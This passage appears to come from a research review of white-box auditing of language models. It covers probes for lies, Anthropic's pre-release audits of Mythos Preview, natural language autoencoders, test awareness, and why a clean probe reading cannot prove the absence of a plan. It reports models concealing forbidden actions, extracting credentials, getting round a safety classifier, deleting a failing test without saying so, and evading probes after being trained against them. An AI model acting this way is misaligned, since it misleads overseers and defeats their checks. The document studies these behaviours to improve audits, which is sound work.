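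Their tests on other kinds of lie suggest that this was part of the problem. The average AUROC of probes with full access fell from 99% to 67% on lies that arose differently, for instance when a model denied knowing something because the user had stated a harmful purpose. On one type of lie, two of the models' probes did no better than guessing. Training on more transcripts of instructed lies slightly worsened the average result for every probe that used hidden states, and more access also worsened results for some kinds of lie. So an auditor who expects unfamiliar forms of deception may gain more from a few examples of different kinds than from thousands of the same kind.

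Other audits depend on access in different ways. Using small classifiers rather than language models, Goyal and colleagues also simulated a dishonest developer who answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only the final yes-or-no prediction did no better than chance at detecting the substitution (an AUROC of about 50%). Access to the underlying score added 8 percentage points on average, the last hidden layer added 6, and the first hidden layer added 5, probably because the first layer still contains information about the input that later layers have discarded. But when the task was to estimate whether a classifier treats two groups differently, more queries helped much more than access to hidden layers. A rule that gave every auditor the same access would therefore provide too little for some audits and more than necessary for others.

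Real investigations can have less access than any of these simulations assume. Goyal and colleagues describe an investigation conducted after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

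## Evidence from model internals in Anthropic's pre-release audits

Unlike the auditors in those experiments, a developer who audits a new model before release has no one who can tell it afterwards whether it was right. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic published two documents about how it handled this problem with Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model. The *System Card* (2026) reports the tests Anthropic ran, and the *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) estimates the risk that the model would take seriously harmful actions on its own initiative.

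Anthropic offered the model only to selected partners, for defensive cybersecurity work. The main reason was the model's hacking ability, which Anthropic had measured from behaviour. Evidence from internals was relevant instead to whether the model concealed what it was doing or behaved well only because it recognised a test.

### The methods

The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. They also computed vectors for emotions, such as frustration, and for character traits, such as caution. They derived the emotion vectors from the model's activations on stories whose characters feel those emotions, and the trait vectors from the activations of models prompted to show those traits. They used the vectors as probes and also to steer the model, by adding them to its activations at every token.

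A newer tool, the activation verbalizer, is a copy of the model trained to turn a single activation into a short text, called an explanation. Anthropic warns that explanations can include invented details, but considers a concept's consistent appearance in them, especially at several tokens, solid evidence that the model represents that concept.

None of the recurring methods listed in the card examines attention weights. The researchers ran these analyses on various early versions of Mythos Preview, so the behaviours they found may not be typical of the version that partners received.

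### Searching training transcripts

Anthropic used features to search for problems in transcripts from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. It identified features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and reward hacking (earning a reward without doing the task as intended). It then flagged a transcript if a feature's highest activation in it was in the top 1% relative to a calibration set. An automated system based on Claude grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded groups in which a feature had activated on something harmless, such as a fictional character's lie. Staff read the most concerning transcripts.

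In one flagged transcript, a feature for "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched the file system for the criteria it would be scored on, which it eventually found. In another, the model had to delete some files, but a bug had left it without the deletion tool, so it emptied them instead. A feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active while it emptied them. The solution was valid, but Anthropic worried that rewarding it could teach the model to ignore restrictions it represents as moral.

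Anthropic fixed some of the problems it found this way, but never used the feature activations as a reward or penalty. Doing so could have taught the model to avoid activating the features without changing its behaviour. The examples show that the search can find real problems. However, Anthropic does not report how many known problems the search misses, so an auditor can conclude little when the search does not flag a transcript.

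### Concealment in earlier versions

In less than 0.001% of interactions during internal testing, earlier versions of Mythos Preview did something they appeared to recognise as forbidden and then tried to hide it. Anthropic examined two such cases closely.

In the first, the model lacked permission to edit certain files. It found a way to insert code that would run with greater privileges into a configuration file, and designed the code to disable itself afterwards. According to a comment in the code, this was to keep later file comparisons clean, an explanation Anthropic considers technically plausible. But features for strategic manipulation were active during the cleanup, and the verbalizer labelled it a "cleanup to avoid detection".

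In the second case, the model had instructions not to read database records that contained the answer to its task. It wrote an overly broad search, saw the answer and submitted it. It also widened the accompanying confidence interval so that the result would not look suspicious, and features for avoiding suspicion were active as it did this. No concerning features had been active when it wrote the search, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the model saw the answer by accident. Related features did become active later in the same transcript, so their earlier inactivity is somewhat informative.

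Internal evidence added little to the second case, because the model had already written in its reasoning that the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight". It added more to the first, where the model gave an innocent reason in its text. Anthropic concludes from such evidence that the earlier versions were aware of being deceptive even where their text left this unclear. But its account of the two cases does not report suppressing the features to test whether this stopped the cover-up, so the evidence shows that information about concealment could be decoded and does not show that the model used it.

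The tools can also support different interpretations of the same act. In another session, a safety classifier blocked the model from writing a dangerous permissions setting into a script. The model acknowledged that the block was appropriate, then left a place in the script where the user could add the setting later. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations were active, but the verbalizer's explanations presented the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic interprets the features as evidence that the model represented the workaround as circumventing a check, but not as wrong. An auditor who saw only the features might have reported that the model intended to deceive.

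### What active features do

Anthropic did run interventions on other misbehaviour. In one session, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit a signed change, but the model lacked the signing credentials. When the model reported this, the user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched for credentials and finally tried to extract them from another program's memory. A feature for unsafe or risky code was active at several points in the session.

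When the researchers subtracted this feature, the model searched for credentials less and pursued the task by ordinary means. When they strongly amplified it, the model also searched less, because it called the task unsafe and refused. In some other settings, moderate amplification of a similar feature made the bad behaviour more common, while stronger amplification mostly led to refusals. Anthropic suggests that such features represent both the forbidden act and a negative judgement of it. An auditor who sees one active therefore can't tell whether it is making the act more or less likely.

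The results for emotion vectors were more consistent. The researchers cut off real transcripts just before a destructive action, such as deleting files without permission, and had the model continue each one many times. Adding vectors for "peaceful" or "relaxed" made destructive actions more common, while adding vectors for negative emotions, such as frustration, made them less common. The negative vectors also made the model deliberate more before acting, which probably explains the difference. Without steering, destructive actions tended to come after high positive and low negative emotion activations. The correlation and the steering results support each other, so together they are better evidence than either alone.

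### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Mythos Preview sometimes wrote that it might be in an evaluation, which Anthropic calls verbalized evaluation awareness. Anthropic uses "latent awareness" for cases where white-box methods suggest that the model represents its situation as a test, and "unverbalized awareness" for those of these cases where the model's text does not mention it.

In automated audits, another model plays out scenarios to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic looked in these audits for signs that the audited model recognised it was being tested. After removing scenarios that openly mentioned evaluation or monitoring, it applied the verbalizer to the token just before each of the audited model's replies. A grader then judged whether the verbalizer's explanation indicated a test, as "This appears to be a simulated AI safety evaluation" would.

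The result depends heavily on the unit counted.

| Unit | Finding |
|---|---|
| Turns in the audits | 7.6% showed awareness, mostly unverbalized; 9.4% were ambiguous; 83.0% showed none |
| Conversation branches in the audits | 71.3% showed no unverbalized awareness, which leaves 28.7% |
| Whole investigations | A majority contained some latent awareness |
| Turns in real coding sessions at Anthropic | About 0.3% showed latent awareness; none showed it in the text |

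The figure of about 29% is a share of branches, not of full transcripts or replies. A branch is a conversation that the audited model sees as a separate context, and one investigation can contain several. Longer conversations are more likely to be counted because they have more turns in which the model could show awareness. If each turn independently had a 7.6% chance of showing awareness, 27% of four-turn conversations and 33% of five-turn conversations would contain at least one such turn. The figure for whole investigations may be high partly because some include "debriefs" near the end that discuss evaluation more openly.

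The real coding sessions served as a control. Only seven of about 2,700 turns were positive, which suggests that the verbalizer does not mention tests indiscriminately. But the audit scenarios were much more dramatic than the coding sessions. In one, a user of a fictional darknet shop tried to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refused and reasoned about nuclear proliferation as if the request were real, while the verbalizer's explanations referred to a "safety evaluation context". Anthropic acknowledges that false signs of awareness might be more common in real situations with higher stakes than coding.

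Anthropic also built an ordinary probe from the difference in average activations between prompts that announced a test and matching prompts that did not. The probe was noisy, and its scores correlated only weakly with the judgements based on the verbalizer. Therefore, either at least one of the two methods is a poor measure of awareness, or they measure different things. Anthropic chose its four published examples, including the uranium case, from transcripts that both methods flagged. This makes those cases more convincing, but it does not validate the 7.6% figure, which came from the verbalizer.

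### Awareness of a grader

The researchers found similar signs in training transcripts. In one, the model had to complete a task without macros, Python or scripts. It used macros anyway and defined an unused variable to indicate that it hadn't used them. The verbalizer described this as a "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics", although the model had written nothing about a grader.

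In another, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke a sixth test, so it deleted that test's file and did not mention this in its report. The verbalizer's explanations referred to grading at about 10% of the tokens, but the sparse autoencoder showed no feature for it. Anthropic trusted the verbalizer and suspected that its autoencoder was too small to have learned such a feature. That may be right, but it is a reason to be cautious when the same kind of autoencoder finds nothing. Anthropic did not test whether awareness of a grader affected what the model did in either case.

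### Suppressing the awareness

To find out whether recognising tests made the model behave better, Anthropic repeated its audits while subtracting vectors related to evaluation. It computed three such vectors from contrasting prompts. The first contrasted an agent that recognises a test with one that doesn't, the second contrasted monitored outputs with unmonitored ones, and the third contrasted an agent that behaves differently when unobserved with one that behaves the same. Anthropic steered at about the highest strength that did not produce strange output. As a control, it used vectors from pairs of sentences unrelated to evaluation, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it.

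Suppression made the model mention being in a test less often and moderately increased misaligned behaviour, with the largest increase in cooperation with human misuse. Deception scores rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10, and suppression had little effect on power-seeking or self-preservation. Even under suppression, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without steering.

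These results suggest that the model's good behaviour in the audits depended partly on representations related to testing, but they do not show that it would behave as badly in real use as it did when steered. A vector for being monitored may also contain some general caution, and removing caution could make a model more willing to help with misuse whether or not it recognises the test. The train vectors control for the disturbance that steering causes, but not for this possible loss of caution. Anthropic ran the experiment on an early version of the model, using scenarios slightly different from those in its main audit.

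### How a verbalizer learns to describe activations

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) explains how Anthropic trains its verbalizers. Researchers usually don't know everything an activation contains, so they cannot grade an explanation directly. They test whether a second model can rebuild the activation from the explanation. The verbalizer and the second model together form a natural language autoencoder (NLA).

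The verbalizer receives an activation h in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes an explanation z. The second model, the reconstructor, reads only z and produces a vector ĥ. Training reduces the average squared distance between the two:

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with the explanations as input and the original activations as targets. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning and gets a higher reward the closer the reconstruction is. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

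FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. An FVE of 0 means the reconstructions are no better than always guessing the average, and 1 means they are perfect. The NLAs in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8, leaving 20 to 40% of the variance unexplained.

This objective doesn't require explanations to be true or even readable. In some early experiments, the text became gibberish while the FVE rose. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and then penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from its starting point. For these summaries, they asked Opus to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

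They also checked whether the two models had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so most of the useful information seems to be in the explanations' ordinary meaning.

### Findings on Claude Opus 4.6 and how researchers checked them

Anthropic had already used NLAs in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, it switched to Russian, and the NLA explanations had referred to Russian well before the first Russian word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five such transcripts, each with a different language. In each, the explanations repeatedly mentioned the language the model would switch to and almost never mentioned other foreign languages.

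The Russian example mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed vodka to champagne. They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in its original language, and later found such examples. This discovery strongly supports their hypothesis, because the training data exist independently of the verbalizer and could have contradicted it.

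In a second case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that the model had calculated the answer in advance and reported that instead of the tool's result.

To check this, the researchers built an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each feature contributes to an output. The graph showed that the model used both its earlier answer and the tool's result, but relied more on the earlier answer. This is the closest the published case studies come to attention analysis, and it relies on estimated effects, not just attention weights.

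The explanations mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues infer that the model registered the discrepancy at that point but had not planned to deceive. The attribution graph supports their account of where the answer came from, but it is weaker support for their claim that there was no plan. That claim rests on the verbalizer's explanations at earlier tokens, which did not mention one.

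They also tested explanations by intervention. For the couplet about the carrot, explanations at the newline mentioned "rabbit" as a likely ending. The researchers changed the explanation so that "rabbit" became "mouse" and "habit" became "house", passed both versions through the reconstructor, and called the difference between the two vectors Δ. They then steered Opus 4.6 at the newline:

h → h + α‖h‖ (Δ / ‖Δ‖)

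The number α sets the strength of the change. The model then wrote lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse", though steering worked only about half the time and some completions were odd. Replacing the entire activation with the reconstructed one changed the rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the researchers used the layer already known to matter for planning, but not in Opus 4.6. The experiment shows that an explanation can identify a direction that affects the rhyme, but a negative result may only mean that the researchers chose the wrong layer.

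In another experiment, the researchers avoided naming the desired output. The system prompt rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation of one token in the prompt and steered the model with the resulting difference vector. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than with a random vector. This suggests that the explanation captured information the model used to choose its answer. But the behaviour itself was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

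### Testing the test-awareness measure

No one can directly observe whether a model represents a conversation as a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether their measure rose and fell when it should. They took 50 random tokens from Opus 4.6's responses in each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if the explanation of any one token indicated an evaluation. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the automated grader on 97% of them.

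The measure was higher on many evaluations than on real conversations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a post about the same research, gives 26% for the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding, and less than 1% for ordinary use of claude.ai. In the destructive-actions test, the model never wrote about being tested. The comparison included real conversations flagged for harmful content or attempts to get past safeguards, which are a harder control because they resemble safety tests. Awareness was low but not zero across the real conversations.

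The other two checks changed the test conditions. Steering Opus 4.6 towards or away from representing a test moved the measure in the expected direction on all six evaluations tried. When Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to make them seem more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same, although some differences were small enough to be noise.

These checks support using NLAs to compare evaluations, but 26% is not an estimate of how often the model recognises a test, because the result depends on the arbitrary choice of 50 tokens. An auditor who relies only on the NLA can also miss awareness that is stated in the transcript. In a test of whether the model would blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, Opus 4.6 wrote that it suspected a test more often than the NLA detected this suspicion. The sampled tokens often fell outside the relevant passage, but even the explanations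 of tokens right next to it did not mention a test.

### The auditing benchmark and reported errors

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested NLAs on the model from the hidden-objective game by Marks and others. The model had learned to exploit known flaws in reward models, which score answers during training. An automated auditor succeeded if it discovered that the model knew its odd habits exploited these flaws. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, auditors succeeded in 12 to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3% without one, even with other interpretability tools.

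The improvement is substantial, but the auditors still failed at least 85% of the time on a model with a serious planted fault. NLAs mainly helped auditors connect an odd habit to its cause, and did not significantly increase the number of odd habits found. When auditors could search only the data from the model's first training stage, which contained documents about the flaws, a plain text search worked well and NLAs added nothing.

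Two features of the experiment make the result harder to interpret. The researchers adapted an earlier grading rubric to give credit for evidence from internals, which was reasonable but may have favoured NLAs. They also started the verbalizer as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the planted documents. An explanation that mentions reward-model flaws might therefore come partly from those weights rather than from the activation. Such an explanation can still help an auditor find the fault, but it is weaker evidence of what the model was representing at that moment.

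The verbalizer could make the same mistake in other audits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that it might infer things that the activation does not contain. They also found that it made false statements about the input text at a substantial rate, which did not fall during training. General themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that recurred across several tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting true claims usually damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but this test was too noisy to verify individual claims. All these checks concern statements about the input, which a person can compare with the text, but nobody can check statements about the model's internal reasoning that way.

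Compute also limits the use of NLAs. Explaining one activation takes about 500 tokens, so running an NLA on every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. The verbalizer may also be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a backdoor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend NLAs mainly for generating hypotheses that other methods can test, and they plan to use NLAs in future audits to check for a model's unspoken awareness that it is being tested.

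### The weight of internal evidence in the risk verdict

In its risk report, Anthropic concludes that the risk from Mythos Preview's misaligned actions is "very low, but higher than for previous models". It bases this on its judgements that the model is unlikely to attempt serious harm and that monitoring and security would probably catch or stop most attempts.

Most of the evidence for the first judgement is behavioural. Anthropic examined how its staff used the model, how the model behaved in audits, what tasks and data it was trained on, and what Anthropic had learned from earlier models. Anthropic also argues that the model couldn't hide a consistent harmful goal across so many situations, because it is bad at keeping secrets. For example, the model was told never to reveal a password, but it couldn't reliably keep it secret in long conversations with investigators who tried to extract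 it. For the second judgement, the main monitoring system uses Claude Opus 4.6 to read the model's text and actions.

Evidence from model internals is secondary in Anthropic's argument. Anthropic says it is "further reassured" by the limited white-box work it has done on recent models. It also uses the suppression experiment to argue that test awareness does not undermine its audits, but its main argument on this point is that its staff's real use of the model is not a test. In the report's summary table, Anthropic rates the mitigating factors for each of six risks as weak or moderate, and none of these factors refers specifically to model internals.

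The suppression experiment matters more for extreme or adversarial situations, which seldom arise in the staff's daily work. Anthropic depends on its audits for these situations, and steering is its evidence that the model did not behave well in them merely because it recognised a test. Anthropic admits that it has no direct evidence that steering would reliably expose a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. Trying steering on a model organism with this behaviour would provide the missing positive control. Anthropic also did not use steering in its most realistic audits, where the model could use real tools on isolated computers.

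Anthropic used model organisms to test its auditing process as a whole. In the latest of four such exercises, the audit failed to detect a model that inserted flaws into code only after working across several sessions with the same memory file, although the monitoring system did detect the harmful behaviour. Anthropic says the failure fits its view that an audit may miss behaviour that rarely or never appears under the conditions tested. It does not report what the white-box tools contributed to the exercise.

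### How Anthropic words absence

Anthropic makes a stronger claim about misaligned goals in Mythos Preview's system card than in the risk report. In the system card, it writes, "We believe that it does not have any significant coherent misaligned goals". This is a claim about the model, though qualified by "we believe", "significant" and "coherent". In the risk report, Anthropic writes, "We did not observe any evidence of coherent misaligned goals", which is a claim only about what it observed.

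The risk report also explains how Anthropic infers the first claim from the second. If the assessment found no unknown dangerous tendencies, either the model has none, or it hid them, or the assessment did not bring them out often or clearly enough for anyone to notice. Anthropic considers the first explanation significantly more likely and holds it with "moderate confidence". It thinks hiding is unlikely because the model has limited ability to keep secrets. It is less able to dismiss the third, particularly for a narrow backdoor that someone planted by tampering with the training data.

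For cover-ups, Anthropic reports "no clear such cases" in the final version of the model, which does not rule out unclear or undetected ones. It writes that tendencies toward the wider group of reckless actions "do not appear to be completely absent".

Anthropic does not always qualify its claims consistently. For the risk that the model might copy itself to an outside server, the summary table lists a "likely lack of propensity" as a mitigating factor. The detailed discussion labels the same factor "Lack of propensity", although the text below the label uses the more cautious "we do not believe". Quoting only that label would overstate Anthropic's claim.

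## What finding no harmful plan can prove

Anthropic goes from "we did not observe" to "it does not have" by inference from a null result, meaning a test that found no signal. Auditors who use probes have to make the same inference. Suppose an auditor runs a coding agent many times, monitoring its hidden states with a probe for planned backdoors, and the score never crosses the threshold. Either the agent had no such plan or the probe missed it. The result is stronger evidence for the first explanation if the probe rarely misses real plans, but auditors seldom know how often it does.

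### Why a probe can show presence but not absence

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) states the problem mathematically. It describes any observer, whether a person, a model or a probe, by the pairs of inputs the observer cannot tell apart. Any verdict the observer reaches from what it perceives must be the same for both inputs in a pair.

For a probe, let h₁ and h₂ be the hidden states that a model produces on two inputs, and let p(h) be the probe's reading. The argument then has three steps:

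1. If p(h₁) and p(h₂) differ, then h₁ and h₂ differ, because one hidden state always gives one reading. The probe has shown that the model distinguishes the two inputs.
2. If the readings are equal, the hidden states may be equal, or they may differ in a way that the probe ignores. The auditor sees the same result in both cases.
3. The auditor can rule out an ignored difference only if the probe gives a different reading for every different hidden state the model can produce.

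Ordinary probes fall far short of that last condition. A linear probe turns a whole hidden state into one number, w · h + b. With w = (1, 0) and b = 0, the hidden states (0.2, 0) and (0.2, 5) both score 0.2, so if only the second number carries the plan, the probe can't detect it. A hidden state with 4,096 numbers can change in 4,095 independent directions without affecting the score. Training usually aligns w with whatever separates the training examples, so the probe is most likely to miss plans unlike anything in the training data.

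This argument assumes only that the reading depends solely on the hidden state. Mahran's wider theory also assumes that a model's reply depends on the input only through the model's perception of it, that no memory carries over from one test to the next, and that any random seed counts as part of the input. It further assumes that observers either distinguish two inputs or confuse them completely. Real perception is noisy and comes in degrees, and Mahran leaves open whether his results extend to it. The theory is also about which inputs an observer can tell apart, and telling inputs apart does not amount to having a plan.

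Behavioural tests also have a limit. A model that draws every distinction a weaker model draws could, in principle, copy the weaker model's behaviour exactly, in which case no test of behaviour alone could tell the two apart. Mahran proves that such a copy exists but doesn't show that a real model could find it. Access to internals is one way round this limit, because a probe doesn't depend on the model's outputs.

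Adding a monitor helps only if it distinguishes at least one pair of inputs that all the existing monitors fail to distinguish. In one of Mahran's examples, a judge reads only the final answers of worked solutions, so it can't tell sound reasoning from flawed reasoning that reaches the same answer. Adding another judge with the same rubric wouldn't help, but adding one that reads only the reasoning would. Similarly, five probes trained on the same examples at the same layer may be little better than one.

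A clean reading therefore cannot prove that there is no plan. The theory shows that a clean reading can occur when a plan exists, but not how often. If it occurs much less often with a plan than without one, a clean reading is still a good reason to think that there is no plan.

### How far a clean reading lowers the probability

Let r be the probability of a harmful plan before the test, s the share of such plans that the probe catches, and f its false-positive rate. By Bayes' rule,

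P(plan, given a clean reading) = r(1 − s) / [r(1 − s) + (1 − r)(1 − f)]

Suppose that 5% of models like this one have a harmful plan, and that the probe catches 90% of plans and raises a false alarm on 5% of models without one. Of 10,000 such models, 50 of the 500 with a plan and 9,025 of the 9,500 without one get a clean reading. The probability that a model with a clean reading has a plan is then 50 / 9,075, or about 0.55%.

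| Plans the probe catches | Probability of a plan after a clean reading | Probability of a plan after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.55% | 49% |
| 30% | 3.7% | 24% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

In the last row, the probe raises alarms equally often whether or not there is a plan, so its reading is not evidence either way. An auditor who saw only the clean readings could not tell which row applied.

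The false-positive rate, which developers of monitors work hard to reduce, has little effect on how strongly a clean reading suggests that there is no plan. If the 90% probe had a false-positive rate of 1% instead of 5%, the probability of a plan after an alarm would rise from 49% to 83%, but the probability after a clean reading would fall only from 0.55% to 0.53%. Validation that concentrates on false alarms therefore does little to support a claim that there is no plan.

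The result depends heavily on the starting probability. If the auditor already had reason to think a plan was 50% likely, the probability of a plan after a clean reading would still be 9.5% with the 90% probe and 42% with the 30% probe. Auditors are most likely to disagree about the starting probability, and if a report states it, readers can substitute their own.

A second clean reading helps if the two probes make their errors independently. Clean readings from two independent probes that each catch 30% of plans would lower the probability of a harmful plan from 5% to 2.8%, and eight such probes would be needed to do at least as well as one probe that catches 90%. If the second probe always gives the same reading as the first, the probability stays at 3.7%, where the first reading left it.

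### Measuring how often a probe misses

Researchers can estimate the share of plans a probe catches by planting plans in model organisms and counting the misses. If the true miss rate were 1%, the chance of testing n independent cases without a miss would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 299. Researchers therefore need about 300 planted cases without a miss to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is at most 1%. If the probe misses one case, they need 473 in total. A bound of 10% requires only 29 cases without a miss.

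These calculations assume independent cases, but 300 transcripts from one model organism are not independent, because that model's training affected the hidden states in all of them. AuditBench's 56 models have only 14 hidden behaviours among them. Even if a probe detected all 14, and they were a random sample of possible behaviours, the same calculation would only give an upper bound of about 19% on its miss rate for new behaviours.

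Planted cases may also differ from real ones in ways that more testing can't fix. Suppose a probe catches 90% of planted plans, but the auditor thinks there is only a 50% chance that real plans resemble them. If they don't, the probe would catch only 5% of real plans. Starting again from a 5% probability that there is a plan, a clean reading lowers that probability to 2.8%. Even if the probe caught every planted plan, the figure would be 2.6%. The auditor would gain far more from evidence that the planted cases are realistic.

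### Conditions for a useful null result

Each condition below excludes a way in which a probe could give a clean reading although the model had a plan.

| What the auditor needs | What could otherwise explain the clean reading |
|---|---|
| A stated scope | The plan arises in situations that nobody tested |
| A positive control | The probe can't detect this kind of plan in this model |
| Tests on new kinds of case | The probe recognises only the kinds of plan in its training data |
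| Several token positions and layers | The plan is somewhere the probe didn't read |
| An intervention | The model uses information that the probe doesn't detect |
| A probe that the developer didn't train the model against | Training changed the probe's score but left the behaviour in place |

Finding no harmful plan in the runs an auditor examined does not show that the model had none in other runs. Mahran shows that his results also hold for a limited set of inputs, but a pass then applies only to that set. If a model planned a backdoor in one of every 10,000 programs it wrote, an auditor who examined 1,000 programs with a perfect probe would have a 90% chance of finding nothing. The auditor would need to examine about 30,000 programs for a 95% chance of finding at least one plan.

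A positive control is most informative when the auditor runs it on the audited model, at the same layers and positions as the main test. In the sandbagging game, such a control led the auditors to discard a probe that would have wrongly cleared one of the sandbagging models. The control should also include weak signals, because a probe that detects an explicit instruction to insert a backdoor might miss a fainter representation of one. The planted-signal test included weak signals for probes of a reasoning model's answer.

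The auditor can test a probe on new kinds of case by leaving whole categories out of its training data. With 14 kinds of planted fault, this means training the probe on 13, testing it on the remaining one, and repeating for each kind. The worst result is often more useful than the average, since nobody knows which kind the audited model resembles. Randomly splitting transcripts into training and test sets would be an easier test, because every kind of fault would appear in both.

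Reading more positions and layers raises the chance of catching a plan, but it also raises the chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent readings, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, about 64% of harmless runs would produce at least one alarm. The auditor therefore has to set the threshold for the whole procedure and measure the catch rate again at that threshold. Using a catch rate measured at a looser threshold would make finding no plan seem like stronger evidence of its absence than it is.

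Interventions can reveal influences that the probe misses. For example, an auditor can copy whole hidden states from a run that produced a suspicious program into one that produced a safe program, a test that doesn't depend on the probe's direction. If the output changed, something in those states must matter, even if the probe's score stayed low. If the output didn't change, that would be weaker evidence that the states don't matter. Seeing no change after removing a concept from a hidden state is also weak evidence, because the removal may be incomplete, as Barez and colleagues point out. An intervention can also fail because of its design, as happened with the six methods that didn't redirect Gemma-2-2B's rhymes.

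### Training a model against a probe

Developers might use probes to train a model as well as to monitor it, which can make a clean reading useless as evidence. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a September study by researchers at ETH Zurich and in Tübingen, tested how such training affects the model and the probe.

The researchers used two models that complied with harmful requests: a version of Llama 3 8B without its refusal behaviour, and Mistral 7B, which had no moderation mechanism to begin with. They trained probes to give a positive score z to hidden states from harmful text. Then they had each model respond to prompts, read its hidden states, and adjusted the model to lower the probe loss, which for one probe and one token is

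loss = max(0, 1 + z)

The loss is zero when z is −1 or lower, which puts the hidden state on the harmless side of the probe's boundary with some margin. A second term in the training objective kept the model's behaviour on ordinary requests close to the original. The training included no examples of refusals or good answers.

In one condition, the researchers froze the probes during training. The probe loss went to zero, but the models' harmfulness score on StrongREJECT, which measures how far responses help with harmful requests, stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ordinary Llama 3 8B scored 0.09 on another set of harmful requests, and 0.76 once the researchers had removed its refusals. Training had moved the hidden states across the probe's boundary, so an auditor using the same probe would have detected no harmfulness in a model that still gave harmful answers. However, probes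 fitted from scratch could still detect it.

In the other condition, the researchers updated the probes after every change to the model to match how it now represented harmfulness. Training this way greatly reduced harmful compliance and largely preserved performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following. New linear probes trained afterwards had AUROCs of 85% to 90%, close to the 88% and 89% for the two models before training. In a separate experiment, the same method raised Qwen3-14B's score on a test of honesty under pressure from 0.47 to as much as 0.75, and new probes could still detect dishonesty almost perfectly.

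After the harmlessness training, the models almost never refused outright. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the retrained Llama model wrote that a "bomb" is an exceptionally tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other responses, especially Mistral's, were disrupted text. The training objective rewards hidden states that the probe classifies as harmless, regardless of what the model then writes.

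The result is encouraging for auditors who can train their own probes, but it covers an easier case than a hidden plan. The researchers fitted and tested the fresh probes on labelled texts from the same dataset, where the harm was in the words themselves. A plan to insert a backdoor 190 lines later isn't yet in the text, and the study doesn't show that a fresh probe could recover such a plan from a model trained against an earlier probe. The researchers also leave open what would happen under stronger optimisation, and they cite successful attacks on monitors of hidden states.

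People disagree about whether developers should train on a model's internals. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* cites AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz's view that developers should never use interpretability signals in training because models may learn to evade them. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, defended research on the practice in February 2026. The paper supports Nanda's view that the question is worth testing, though its frozen probes failed in the way Mowshowitz fears.

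Even without settling that dispute, an auditor needs to know whether the developer trained against the probe or repeatedly adjusted the model until the probe stopped raising alarms. If so, the catch rate measured beforehand may no longer apply. Mahran makes a similar but more general point that a probe provides an independent check only to the extent that the model can't shape the activations the probe reads.

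### Two views of what interpretability can deliver

Before these results, Nanda (2025) had argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that current lines of research will probably not produce highly reliable ways to evaluate or monitor superintelligent systems, whether through interpretability or any other method. According to a summary of the post, his reasons are that interpretability methods make errors, that researchers have no ground truth to check them against, and that the absence of deception is hard to prove. The same difficulties make the miss rate of a backdoor probe hard to estimate.

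*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* argues for a portfolio of imperfect methods rather than a return to behavioural tests alone, since a sufficiently intelligent system could get round those too. Besides interpretability, it mentions fine-tuning a model to be more forthcoming and setting up honeypots, which are situations meant to trick a model into revealing its intent. Suppose the other methods in a portfolio miss 20% of harmful plans. A probe that catches 30% of what they miss would reduce this to 14%. Even a mediocre probe can therefore help, but not if it misses the same plans as the other methods.

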